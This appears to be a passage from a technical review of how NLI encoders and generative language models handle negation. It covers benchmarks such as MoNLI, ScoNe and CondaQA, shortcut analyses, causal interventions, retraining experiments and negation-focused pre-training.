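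MultiNLI seems to reward models for noticing whether only one of the two sentences is negated, even if they don't work out what the "not" applies to. If both sentences contain "not", a model can ignore the negations and compare the rest. Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the negated part of one sentence had a counterpart in the other. It did in 76% of the contradictions, but the counterpart was itself negated in only 2%. Among entailments, 39% had a counterpart, and in two thirds of those both sides were negated.

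This rule gives contradiction for "Katherine is not from India", because only the hypothesis is negated. It would also explain why DeBERTa scored 5% on the ScoNe examples where a single "not" reverses the entailment, because the "not" is in both sentences. But the rule would give the right answer for "but not", so it can't explain that failure unless the model also uses the overlap shortcut or doesn't count "but not" as negating the sentence.

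### What BERT fills in before fine-tuning

The problem may start before fine-tuning. In a cloze test, the researcher hides a word and looks at how a pre-trained model fills the gap, as it did in pre-training. A good model should fill "A spoon is a ___" and "A spoon is not a ___" differently.

Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) adapted such sentences from experiments on human readers. BERT did well at naming the category a noun belongs to, but showed "clear failures with the meaning of negation". Ettinger advises caution because the test sets are small. Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) applied the idea to factual statements and found that models don't distinguish sentences like "Birds can ___" from "Birds cannot ___".

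When a model fills the gap in "A robin is not a ___" with "bird", that is only indirect evidence about NLI, because "bird" is a likely word near "robin" whatever the sentence claims. Encoders scored close to 100% on ScoNe after brief fine-tuning on similar examples, which would have been difficult if pre-training had left them with no usable information about "not". Pre-training may well leave models inclined to ignore negation, but they can still learn to handle it.

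The table sets the four explanations against the results.

| Explanation | Error it predicts | Result it fits | Result it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words signal contradiction | Invented contradictions when the hypothesis is negated | "Katherine is not from India" | False neutrals after "and false is not true"; "but not" |
| Shared words signal entailment | Missed contradictions when the hypothesis repeats the premise | "But not"; HANS | "Katherine is not from India" |
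| Training data let models ignore negation | Same answer with and without "not" | ScoNe | Any invented contradiction |
| Pre-training didn't teach negation | Same answer with and without "not", even before fine-tuning | Cloze tests | Quick success after fine-tuning on ScoNe |

### Hiding the premise and deleting the negation

A hypothesis-only classifier is the simplest check on a new test set. If it scores well, a high score for the full model is weak evidence that the model uses the premise. The method is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one with ELECTRA, an encoder that, like DeBERTaV3, learned to spot substituted words.

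In *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) applied the check to datasets for 36 linguistic phenomena, including negation and monotonicity. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset, once with whole pairs and once with hypotheses only. In a third of the datasets, both models scored high, so the full model's success might come from artifacts. In 31%, the full model scored high and the hypothesis-only model scored low, which is the result a test maker wants.

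They also measured how much a model gains from seeing the input by comparing it with a model given an empty string. Negation tied for the highest gain of the 36 phenomena, at 1.13, and monotonicity had the lowest, at −1.57. A negative value means the model predicted the labels worse with the sentences than without them. Learning to handle "not" is evidently very different from learning that "not" reverses entailment.

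A hypothesis-only score measures a shortcut in the dataset, which a particular encoder may or may not use. To check the encoder, a tester can keep the hypothesis and replace the premise with an unrelated one. For the hypothesis "Katherine is not from India", the premise "The bridge opened in 1932" should give neutral. A model that still predicts contradiction is using the hypothesis alone. If it switches to neutral, it was comparing the two sentences, perhaps by detecting that only one was negated.

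A model that ignores negation keeps its answer when deleting "not" changes the correct label, and one that overreacts to negation changes its answer when the deletion leaves the label the same. Hartmann and colleagues found both errors in multilingual BERT, so the tester has to report them separately.

### Swapping words

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, tested three pre-BERT models by swapping one word of the premise with one word of the hypothesis. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a girl hugging her brother on a footbridge, and the hypothesis is that a pair of siblings are on a bridge. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, because the premise no longer specifies the kind of bridge.

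Swapping general and specific words like these lowered the accuracy of the strongest model on ordinary SNLI data from 89.8% to 64.8%. On the pairs whose label had changed, accuracy was 31.5%. The researchers call this insensitivity, meaning that the model repeats its old answer because the new pair looks like the old one. Swapping opposites such as "sunset" and "sunrise", which leaves the label at contradiction, lowered accuracy only from 97.0% to 93.3%.

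The models had also learned which label usually goes with a pair of words. The same model's accuracy was 68.1% when the usual label was wrong for the swapped opposites. So a label can depend on a cue that neither sentence contains by itself and that a hypothesis-only classifier would miss.

None of these swaps involved "not". If a model also keeps its old answer after an ordinary one-word change, its failure to react to an added "not" may have nothing to do with negation. A negation test therefore also needs edits that change the label without adding a negative word.

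Rewording the hypothesis can also show whether a model's errors on the "but not" template come from word overlap or from ignoring "not". With the premise "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer", the hypothesis "Stephen dances for a living" is still a contradiction, but it shares few words with the premise. A model that ignores "not" should still answer "entailment", while one that relies on overlap should move towards "neutral".

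### Looking inside BERT with MoNLI

All of these tests infer the cause from the model's behavior. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) also changed the model's internal activations while it ran. They first built MoNLI, the dataset on which ScoNe is based.

In MoNLI, as in ScoNe, the two sentences differ in one noun. The replacement nouns come from WordNet, a database of word relations. Each sentence in a pair, such as "The three children are not holding plants" and the same sentence with "flowers", serves once as the premise and once as the hypothesis. MoNLI has 1,476 examples without "not" and 1,202 with it, and the two labels are equally common.

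The table gives accuracy in percent for four models trained on SNLI, and again after further training on part of the negated examples.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI after further training | MoNLI with "not" after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of word vectors | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| Plain recurrent network | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
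| ESIM, a recurrent network with attention | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

A model that had learned the word relations but ignored "not" would be wrong on the negated examples about as often as it was right on the others. For BERT, that predicts 5.6% accuracy on the negated examples, and it scored 2.2%. So BERT had learned that flowers are plants but applied this in the wrong direction on almost every negated example.

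Adding MultiNLI to SNLI's training data raised the number of examples with a negation in both sentences from 38 to about 18,000. This barely affected the failure, so a shortage of such examples probably doesn't explain it. Geiger and colleagues suspect that the added examples don't show how "not" reverses entailment. This fits the idea that MultiNLI mostly teaches models to compare which sentences are negated.

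For the further training, Geiger and colleagues made sure that no noun pair in the test part had appeared in the training part. BERT reached 90.0% and kept its SNLI score. This alone is weak evidence that it had learned a general rule, because the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and can't represent scope, did even better. All the added training examples contained "not", so reversing every answer would work. Geiger and colleagues also call the evidence weak, which is why they then looked inside BERT.

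The rule they hoped to find has three steps:

1. Work out whether the premise's noun is more general or more specific than the hypothesis's noun.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that relation.
3. Output the result as the label.

If BERT follows this procedure, some vector inside it should hold the result of step 1. The 36 candidates were the vectors for the two nouns and the front marker in each of the 12 layers. A probe, a small classifier that takes one of these vectors as input, could predict the relation from all of them except the front marker's vectors in the first two layers. This shows that the information is present, but BERT might not use it.

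The researchers tested whether a vector in BERT holds the relation between the two nouns by replacing it with a vector from another sentence pair. Suppose BERT is processing a pair with "not" in which "trees" becomes "elms", so the label is entailment. The researchers stop at one layer and replace the vector for "elms" with the one BERT computed at the same position for a pair in which "pugs" becomes "dogs". Then they let BERT finish. If the vector holds the relation, BERT should now behave as if the premise's noun were the more specific one and answer neutral. If the second pair instead has the same relation as the first, the answer should stay the same.

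They made this replacement for every pair of examples in MoNLI, about seven million in all, at the most promising position, the hypothesis noun in layer 3. Then they searched for groups of examples in which every replacement gave the answer the rule predicts, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If replacements had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10<sup>−8</sup>.

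So on these examples, BERT does use a stored noun relation and reverses it for "not". But the largest group is under 4% of MoNLI and covers only 13 of its 69 specific nouns. These figures are a lower limit, because the test is very strict in requiring every replacement in a group to succeed, and BERT may store the relation elsewhere for other examples. "Partially" in the paper's title is fair. The experiment tested BERT only after the further training, so it can't show what happened inside the version that scored 2.2%.

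### Later interventions on encoders

Probes provide some evidence about models with ordinary NLI training. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) trained probes to detect whether the sentence around a word preserves or reverses entailment. This information was notably weak in models with high benchmark scores, and a model that barely represents it can hardly reverse a relation when the sentence requires it.

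Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tried to test whether models use the information that probes find. Amnesic probing deletes the directions in a vector that a probe relies on and checks whether the model's answers change. They introduced the opposite, mnestic probing, which deletes everything except those directions. Their paper also describes pitfalls that have made such experiments hard to interpret. One general difficulty is that a vector with hundreds of dimensions can hold the same information many times over, so deleting one copy may have no effect even if the model uses that information.

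Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, went back to changing the text. Each of their items puts two related words, such as "fruit" and "strawberries", into the same sentence. They change either the words or the sentence around them, and count how often the model's answer changes:

- If the right label changes, the answer should change every time. The share of items on which it does is the model's sensitivity.
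- If the right label stays the same, the answer should never change. The share on which it does shows how easily irrelevant wording affects the model.

The table shows the results of more than 20,000 word changes of each kind. In the accuracy column, neutral and contradiction count as one label.

| Model and training data | Answer changed when it should | Answer changed when it shouldn't | Accuracy on matched MultiNLI |
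|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 35.0% | 34.1% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 61.3% | 34.3% | 94.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, four NLI datasets | 68.2% | 29.4% | 93.6% |

The BERT row is suspect because the model scored only 76.6% on SNLI with two labels merged. Merging labels can't lower accuracy, and other researchers get about 90% with all three. The RoBERTa rows are more believable, and they show that those models respond to word relations fairly well.

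By contrast, of the eight models that Rozanova and colleagues tested, the two RoBERTa models were the least sensitive to changes in the surrounding sentence, despite scoring around 94% on MultiNLI. They were also the least affected by irrelevant changes, but only because they seldom changed their answers at all. The RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI changed its answer no more often when the new sentence reversed the entailment than when it didn't. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that it treats entailment as running in the usual direction regardless of words like "not".

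Two features of the test limit that conclusion. The program combines words and sentences freely, so some items are nonsense, such as "All fruit study English", and a model might reasonably treat those differently. Also, both sentences in an item always contain the same negation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about why encoders miss the reversal in "not an animal" and "not a dog", but it can't explain why they invent contradictions when only the hypothesis contains "not".

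## Retraining a model to see whether the failure goes away

A model may fail a negation test because its training data lacked similar sentences or because it can't learn to handle them from examples. Retraining helps distinguish these causes. Researchers fine-tune the model further on some examples of the kind it fails on, then test it on others they held back. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) called this inoculation by fine-tuning. If a few hundred examples fix the problem, the original training data probably lacked them. If thousands don't, the cause may be the architecture, doubtful labels or a bias that the original data keep reinforcing.

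A high score after retraining is ambiguous, because the model may have learned only patterns specific to that test. To check, the researcher needs a second test with the same logic in different words. The researcher also needs to measure ordinary NLI accuracy again, because retraining can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### One clause learned by heart

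In 2018, Naik and colleagues tried retraining with the test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. They added the clause to a copy of every MultiNLI training pair and retrained two pre-BERT models on the originals and copies together. Then they tested the models on the same clause and on a new one, "green is not red". The table gives accuracy in percent on the matched half of the data.

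| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | Ordinary pairs | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Plain recurrent network | "false is not true" | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Plain recurrent network | "green is not red" | – | 49.0 |
| Nie and Bansal's network | Ordinary pairs | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| Nie and Bansal's network | "false is not true" | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| Nie and Bansal's network | "green is not red" | – | 49.9 |

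The plain network recovered almost completely on the clause it had trained on. On the new clause it scored 49.0%, about where it had stood on the old clause before retraining. So it had learned to skip one particular string of words, and the "not" in the new clause got no benefit from that. Nie and Bansal's network lost nearly eight points on ordinary pairs. (The paper's text says that it got worse on every test, but the printed scores show a gain of about ten points on the old clause.)

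Training on the same clause hundreds of thousands of times encourages a model to memorise it, and training on hundreds of different empty clauses might have worked better. The experiment still shows that a recovered score is weak evidence that the failure is gone when the training and test items share their wording.

### New names in old patterns

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, varied the words but kept the sentence patterns. A semantic fragment is a small slice of English that a program can generate and label by formal rules. Six of their eight fragments cover basic logic, including negation, and two cover monotonicity. The rules for negation work like this:

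| Hypothesis for "Dave has only visited Israel" | Gold label |
|---|---|
| Dave didn't visit Israel. | Contradiction |
| Dave didn't visit Russia. | Entailment |
| Bill didn't visit Israel. | Neutral |

All three hypotheses contain "didn't", so a model can't get the label from the presence of a negation. (The paper's overview prints one pair of the second type with the label contradiction, which its own rules make an entailment. This is presumably a slip.)

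BERT-base, fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI, averaged 47.3% on the six logic fragments. Richardson and colleagues then continued its training on between 50 and 3,000 examples of each fragment, which often took only minutes. They repeated this with many learning rates and other settings, and kept the version with the highest combined score:

combined score = ½ × (accuracy on the fragment + accuracy on ordinary NLI data)

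Retraining raised BERT's average to 98.0% on the logic fragments, and from 62.8% to 97.8% on the monotonicity fragments. BERT lost only 1.3 points on MultiNLI. An older model that is insensitive to word order reached 71.7% on the logic fragments and lost 6.7 points on MultiNLI, so retraining can reveal the limits of an architecture as well as gaps in the data.

The names of people and places in the logic tests never appeared in training, and BERT also handled a version of the monotonicity test in which all the nouns and verbs were new, so it had learned more than a list of words. But the patterns were the same in training and testing, and Richardson and colleagues do not settle how far the skill extends beyond them. DeBERTa failed on ScoNe's double negations after training on single ones, which is a reason to doubt that such skills extend far.

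Choosing the settings by the combined score probably made a big difference to how much performance the models lost elsewhere. Tarunesh and colleagues retrained BERT and RoBERTa on CLCD, an earlier set of logic templates from which Richardson's team built most of its logic fragments, and kept whichever version did best on the new data. RoBERTa lost 30 points on Tarunesh's templates about time and 28 on those about numbers. It also lost 10 on "and", "or" and "respectively", which CLCD might have been expected to help with. BERT gained 2 points on those words but lost 23 on time.

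### Ten examples per template

The same team retrained RoBERTa-large on LoNLI, the team's own suite. With 1% of the 363,000 examples, or about ten per template, a RoBERTa already fine-tuned on MultiNLI reached 100% on 13 of the 17 capabilities, including negation. The exceptions were implicature, numbers, quantifiers and taxonomy. A RoBERTa with no NLI training did very badly with 1% of the data but came close to 100% on every capability with 2%.

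These numbers don't show that retraining fixed the failure, because every example from a template has the same gold label, and the training and test examples came from the same templates. A model can score 100% just by recognising which of 363 patterns an example follows and recalling the label. Ten examples are evidently enough for that.

A better check is to leave one capability out of training. Tarunesh and colleagues did this for each of the 17 capabilities, training on 80% of the remaining examples. The models scored near 99% on the capabilities they had trained on. On the missing one, RoBERTa averaged 70.5% with MultiNLI training and 64.8% without it. When the missing capability was Boolean reasoning, which includes the "respectively" templates, both models scored 57%.

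Negation isn't among the capabilities that suffered most when their templates were left out of training. That may be because "not" also appears in the Boolean and implicature templates, so it stays in the training data even when the negation templates are left out. Withholding negation properly would require removing every template with a negation cue.

Even a gain on material left out of training can mislead. When Tarunesh and colleagues trained the MultiNLI version on a single capability and tested it on the others, scores on numbers rose by 13 points on average and scores on space by 10. The other templates contain hardly any information about numbers or space, so they attributed these gains to accidental patterns.

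### Why the MultiNLI pairs resist

Hossain and colleagues retrained on more natural sentences, which they made by adding "not" to the main verbs in SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE pairs. For each dataset, they added 1,050 of the new pairs (70%) to the original training data and tested on the other 450. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after retraining. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common label, calculated over all the new pairs.

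| Source of the pairs | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 59.3 → 83.8 | 61.1 → 87.3 | 64.4 → 88.2 | 78.9 |
| SNLI | 43.3 → 69.1 | 53.1 → 74.2 | 52.0 → 75.3 | 56.5 |
| MultiNLI | 63.8 → 66.4 | 64.4 → 70.4 | 64.0 → 67.3 | 39.3 |

The gains are largest on RTE but more convincing on SNLI. On RTE, a model that learned only to answer "not entailment" whenever it saw an added "not" would reach about 79%, which accounts for 14 to 20 of the roughly 25 points gained. On SNLI, the models finish 13 to 19 points above the score for a constant answer.

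On MultiNLI, gains of 3 to 6 points are hard to tell from noise, because each score on 450 pairs has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Hossain and colleagues point out that MultiNLI's sentences are longer and come from more genres. The size of the original training set can't explain the small gains, because the new pairs were well under 1% of the data for SNLI too. Some of the difficulty may come from the labels, since annotators agreed on them less than they did for the other two datasets.

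Bhattarai and Erk (2024), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, attribute the failure to the neutral label. They fine-tuned the small version of ELECTRA, with about 14 million parameters, on MultiNLI and got 61.0% on the pairs with added negation. They then replaced every neutral pair in the training and test data with an entailment or a contradiction. The same model scored 88.9%, without special training on negation.

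Some of that jump comes from having two labels to choose from instead of three. A model could also answer "contradiction" when only one sentence has an added "not" and "entailment" when both do. Based on the label counts Hossain and colleagues published, this simple rule would get about 72% of the non-neutral pairs right. ELECTRA scored well above that, so it was using more than the position of the "not".

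The explanation fits the logic of negation. Flipping the label between entailment and contradiction works for most negated hypotheses, but 42% of the MultiNLI pairs with only a negated premise are neutral, as are 47% of those with two negations. A model that has learned to flip will get these wrong. The fragments and templates mainly supply more examples of flipping, which wouldn't help.

### Changing what the model predicts before fine-tuning

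Fine-tuning on negated pairs teaches a model only one task, so several groups have tried to teach negation earlier, by continuing pre-training with a new exercise, so that the benefit would carry over to any later task. They had reason to think that filling in hidden words isn't enough. Bhattarai and Erk describe an experiment in which Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT from scratch on artificial sentences with and without "not". It did well on the training sentences but very badly on new ones. When they fine-tuned the same model to judge whether statements were true, it reached 100% on both.

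Hosseini and colleagues (2021) kept the hidden-word exercise but changed the penalty for false statements. The usual loss for a hidden word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right word, so training pushes *p* up. For "___ is not the capital of Germany", the model should avoid "Berlin", so the loss becomes

−log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is now the probability of "Berlin". At *p* = 0.9 the loss is 2.3, and at *p* = 0.1 it is only 0.1. This is called unlikelihood training. To stop BERT from forgetting what it knew, Hosseini and colleagues also trained it to match the original BERT's predictions on sentences without negation. The exercise tells the model which word is wrong, though not which words would be right.

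Bhattarai and Erk used the exercise that ELECTRA shares with DeBERTaV3, marking words as original or replaced. In "Berlin is the capital of Germany", every word should count as original. In "Berlin is not the capital of Germany", one word should count as replaced, which makes the "not" matter directly. They built two sets of material:

- The first came from the pairs by Hossain and colleagues. A program joined each premise to its hypothesis with a word such as "thus" and marked the words that differed from an entailed version of the same pair. This gave only 1,448 examples.
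- The second had 140,000 examples from a collection of factual statements and their negations.

Each set also included a lot of ordinary text from books and Wikipedia, and the extra training took about an hour on one GPU. The first set had little effect, raising accuracy on the negated RTE pairs by 4 points and lowering it on the ordinary ones by 3. The second did much better on RTE. Neither set included neutral examples, the type that Bhattarai and Erk found to be the obstacle on MultiNLI.

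Hossain and Blanco (2022), in *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding*, added new NLI training data without changing pre-training. They collected pairs of sentences that mean the same although only one contains a negation, such as "There is no more than one Truth" and "And there is only one truth". To find them, they searched 14.6 million English sentences with Norwegian or Spanish translations for cases where only one side had a negation cue, then translated the foreign sentence back into English. This gave 153,273 usable pairs, from about 1% of the sentences. Each pair supplies two entailments for training, one in each direction.

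This material consists of entailments in which only one sentence is negated. In MultiNLI, that mismatch mostly goes with contradiction, so these pairs can teach a model not to rely on it. Only 78 of 100 sampled pairs were correct, however, and some of the others had opposite meanings, which teaches the model a false entailment. Hossain and Blanco report that after this training, a RoBERTa classifier always did better on inputs with negation, and about as well or slightly better on inputs without it.

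In later work, Rezaei and Blanco added an affirmative paraphrase to the model's input instead. On the question-answering test CondaQA, RoBERTa-large scored 67.1% with the paraphrase and 64.9% without it.

### Judging which sentence comes next

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* trains a model on pairs of neighbouring Wikipedia sentences. In one task, the model is given only the first sentence and predicts whether the next will contain a negation. In the other, it is given two sentences and predicts whether the second followed the first. The false continuations are the true ones with a "not" added or removed. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images". The two differ in little besides the negation, so a model that ignores it has little basis for telling them apart.

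The researchers wrote grammar rules to make these edits, and the rules worked in 96 of 100 sampled cases. They first tried generative models, which kept making other changes that preserved the meaning. When asked to delete "not" from a sentence about an uninsulated boiler, Llama-2 produced an argument about the physics of heat. The rules produced 6.4 million sentence pairs, but training on up to a million was enough.

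Judging continuations worked better than predicting negation, and doing both seldom helped further. Training also worked better when the program both added and removed negations. With the full data, RoBERTa-base improved from 48.2% to 57.3% on CondaQA, but it reached only 49.8% when the program just added negations and 49.5% when it just removed them. If the program edits in only one direction, the model can tell which continuation is false by checking for "not", without reading the first sentence.

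The CondaQA gains are good evidence that the training carries over to other negation cues, because the edits involve only "not", "n't" and "never", while CondaQA has over 200 cues. The share of cases that RoBERTa-base answered correctly both with the negation and with it undone rose from 11.1% to 34.6%. On the same measure, BERT-large rose from 13.6% to 25.5% and RoBERTa-large from 45.8% to 50.1%, but BERT-base didn't improve (14.1% before and 13.7% after).

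### Large gains on RTE, almost none on MultiNLI

The NLI results are much less encouraging. This table shows percent accuracy on the pairs with added negation, before and after each kind of extra pre-training. The ELECTRA row is for pre-training on the factual statements, and the last four rows are for the continuation exercise. The starting scores for unlikelihood training are Rezaei and Blanco's measurements of BERT-base without extra pre-training.

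| Exercise | Encoder | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | BERT-base | 52.7 → 74.5 | 44.8 → 46.0 | 63.5 → 60.9 |
| Marking replaced words | ELECTRA-Small | 50.4 → 70.3 | 46.9 → 42.3 | 61.0 → 61.6 |
| Judging continuations | BERT-base | 52.7 → 74.5 | 44.8 → 47.4 | 63.5 → 65.0 |
| Judging continuations | BERT-large | 53.4 → 78.9 | 50.0 → 52.7 | 67.5 → 67.7 |
| Judging continuations | RoBERTa-base | 58.7 → 78.7 | 55.2 → 54.6 | 67.1 → 66.5 |
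| Judging continuations | RoBERTa-large | 84.7 → 87.2 | 56.0 → 56.5 | 69.9 → 69.9 |

Every method improves results on RTE, and none changes the MultiNLI score by more than 3 points. Fine-tuning the same model twice can produce differences of that size, so the MultiNLI results and most of the SNLI results are best read as no change.

Answering "not entailment" every time would score 78.9% on the negated RTE pairs, which also makes the gains there less impressive. Of the six treated models, only RoBERTa-large beats that score, and it already did before treatment. BERT-large matches it. It scores 80.2% on pairs with a negated premise, 91.0% on pairs with a negated hypothesis and 65.6% on pairs with both, and these are exactly the shares of "not entailment" labels in the three groups. It almost certainly gives that answer to every pair with an added "not". It doesn't do this on ordinary RTE pairs,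 where it scores 66.5% and the constant answer would get 52.7%. So the 25-point gain probably reflects a new shortcut, in which the model treats a negative word as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow.

Fine-tuning on SNLI may undo some of the benefit. Bhattarai and Erk found that ELECTRA's loss on the negated SNLI pairs was lowest after 156 to 273 training steps, or roughly 10,000 to 17,000 of the half-million pairs, and then rose. Negation is so rare in SNLI that most of the remaining training rewards patterns unrelated to it.

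After retraining, no model in the table lost a full point of accuracy on standard SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. The clearest damage was to factual knowledge. After Rezaei and Blanco trained RoBERTa-large on both of their exercises together, the share of facts it completed correctly in one large collection fell from 15.5% to 3.7%. Training on either exercise alone changed such scores by less than two points.

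### A retraining test for "but not" and "rarely"

For "but not", a tester could fine-tune on "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer" with all six hypotheses from the balanced set, using about ten professions. They could then test the model on the same pattern with new professions, and on the same claims in new constructions, such as "Janet is a dancer, but Stephen isn't" and "Unlike Stephen, Janet is a dancer". A model that has only learned the pattern should do well on the new professions and badly on the new constructions. Testing on MultiNLI before and after fine-tuning would show any loss of accuracy there.

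The same approach would work for "rarely". Rezaei and Blanco's pre-training edits don't include the word, so their models could be used to test whether training on "not" and "never" transfers to it. If fine-tuning on the "rarely" items also fixes "seldom" and "hardly ever", the model has probably learned something about approximate negators as a group. The items need neutral pairs, such as "Ana rarely, if ever, cycles to work" with "Ana sometimes cycles to work", because a model trained only on opposites could get every answer right by flipping the label.

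## Giving the same tests to generative language models

A generative language model can take an NLI test without fine-tuning. The tester puts the premise, the hypothesis and a question into a prompt, and the model continues the text. However, the score can change with choices that hardly matter for an encoder, such as what to call the labels.

### How a prompt changes the test

A fine-tuned encoder can output only the three labels and has been trained on many thousands of examples of each. A generative model scores every word piece in its vocabulary, so the tester has to decide how to get a label from it. Doan and colleagues use a prompt that defines T as "must be true", F as "must be false" and U as "cannot be determined", and ends with "Answer:". They take whichever of the three letters scores highest as the model's label.

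The alternative is to let the model write and then search its text for a label, which fails if the text contains no label. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave unusable answers up to 96% of the time, until the researchers restricted its output to "yes" or "no".

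Models can also be biased toward particular label words. Two of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tested answered T to almost every prompt, whatever it contained.

Worked examples in the prompt can teach a model the tester's conventions, such as whether "some" implies "not all". They can also bias its answers. Hasan and colleagues cite 2021 research in which models favoured the label that appeared most often, or most recently, among the examples. Testers should therefore balance the labels and vary their order.

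A model can also reason before it answers by writing out intermediate steps, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. InstructGPT got its best ScoNe score this way. Several studies from 2026 leave reasoning out, either by switching it off or by reading the answer from the first word piece. Their scores measure a model's immediate answer, which may be worse than the answer it would give after reasoning.

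### The first broad tests, in 2023

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on existing negation benchmarks. The models were often insensitive to the presence of a negation, did not capture the meanings of negative words, and failed to reason with negated statements. According to Hasan and colleagues' summary, larger models did no better, or did worse, and only training to follow instructions reduced the problem.

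*This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) contains about 400,000 generated sentences about common knowledge, some true and some false, and two thirds of them include a negation. The largest open models at the time classified affirmative sentences well but struggled with negative ones. Fine-tuning on negative sentences raised the scores, but the improvement did not generalise well.

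### NLI scores since then

The most direct NLI results from 2026 are for small models. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco tested two Llama 3.2 models on ScoNe and the negated half of MoNLI, without giving them worked examples. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of encoders fine-tuned on SNLI. Guessing scores 50% on both tests.

| Model | MoNLI with "not" | ScoNe |
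|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on SNLI | 6.0 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on SNLI | 6.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 43.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 48.5 | 53.4 |

As in the original MoNLI study, the encoders score far below 50% on MoNLI because they apply the noun relations in the wrong direction. The Llama models score close to chance on both tests, so their higher MoNLI scores are not evidence that they handle "not" better.

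Tan and Blanco mainly asked which negation cues are most useful in extra pre-training. They built 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia for one of Rezaei and Blanco's exercises, in which the model predicts from one sentence whether the next contains a negation. A third of the examples have affixes such as "un-" and "-less", a third single words such as "not", and a third longer expressions such as "no longer". The table shows percent accuracy before and after training on each kind.

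| Extra pre-training | RoBERTa-large, CondaQA | Llama 3B, CondaQA | RoBERTa-large, ScoNe | Llama 3B, ScoNe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 58.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Affixes | 68.0 | 59.6 | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| Single words | 65.2 | 59.1 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| Longer expressions | 65.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 63.8 |

Affixes gave the best results on CondaQA. Tan and Blanco suggest that models already handle common single words fairly well, and that affixes are more varied, with 167 different cues against 36 for single words. "Not" alone accounts for 42% of the single-word examples. When they limited each kind to six cues with equal numbers of examples, affixes still gave the best results, but for RoBERTa the lead over single words shrank to 0.3 points.

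Much of RoBERTa's gain may have nothing to do with negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained the models on affirmative sentences, using the ordinary task of judging whether one sentence follows another. They conclude that this made the models worse. It usually did, but RoBERTa's CondaQA score rose from 54.1% to 63.9%, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 14 from affixes.

Llama's gain on ScoNe, from 53.4% to 64.4%, is also ambiguous. A model that understands the nouns but ignores every negation scores about 67% there, so Llama may have got better at the nouns rather than at negation. Separate scores for the six conditions would settle this.

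Larger models make some of the same errors on harder sentences. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) pairs the premise "In the nilpotent case, this nerve is known to be a Kan complex" with the hypothesis "This nerve is not known to be a Kan complex." The right label is neutral, because the premise covers only one case, but the models answered "contradiction". They seem to have compared the main clauses and ignored the condition, much as a model does when it reacts to a "not" in only one sentence. The mathematicians accepted that "numerous examples" entails "two examples", but the models rejected this. That disagreement is harder to score, since "two" often suggests "exactly two".

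No study appears to have published scores for a current frontier model on ScoNe, MoNLI, NaN-NLI, MED, the LoNLI templates or the pairs by Hossain and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from three 2026 studies that tested such models on other tasks involving negation.

### "Probably", "might" and a missing neutral label

Hasan and colleagues tested probability words in July 2026. "Probably" is close to "often", since both set a threshold, one on likelihood and the other on frequency. "It is probable that Savir and Ashwin will be at the party" implies that Savir will probably be there. But even if each of them will probably be there, it may not be probable that both will.

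The benchmark has 14,320 prompts from 15 templates, 11 with valid inferences and 4 with invalid ones. The researchers asked each question in affirmative and negated forms, such as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?", and turned reasoning off where they could. Their main measure is the floor, the lower of two accuracies:

floor = min(accuracy where "yes" is right, accuracy where "no" is right)

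A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, and random guessing scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters led with 67.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%. The smallest Qwen3 accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences in affirmative questions, but it also accepted nearly all the invalid ones.

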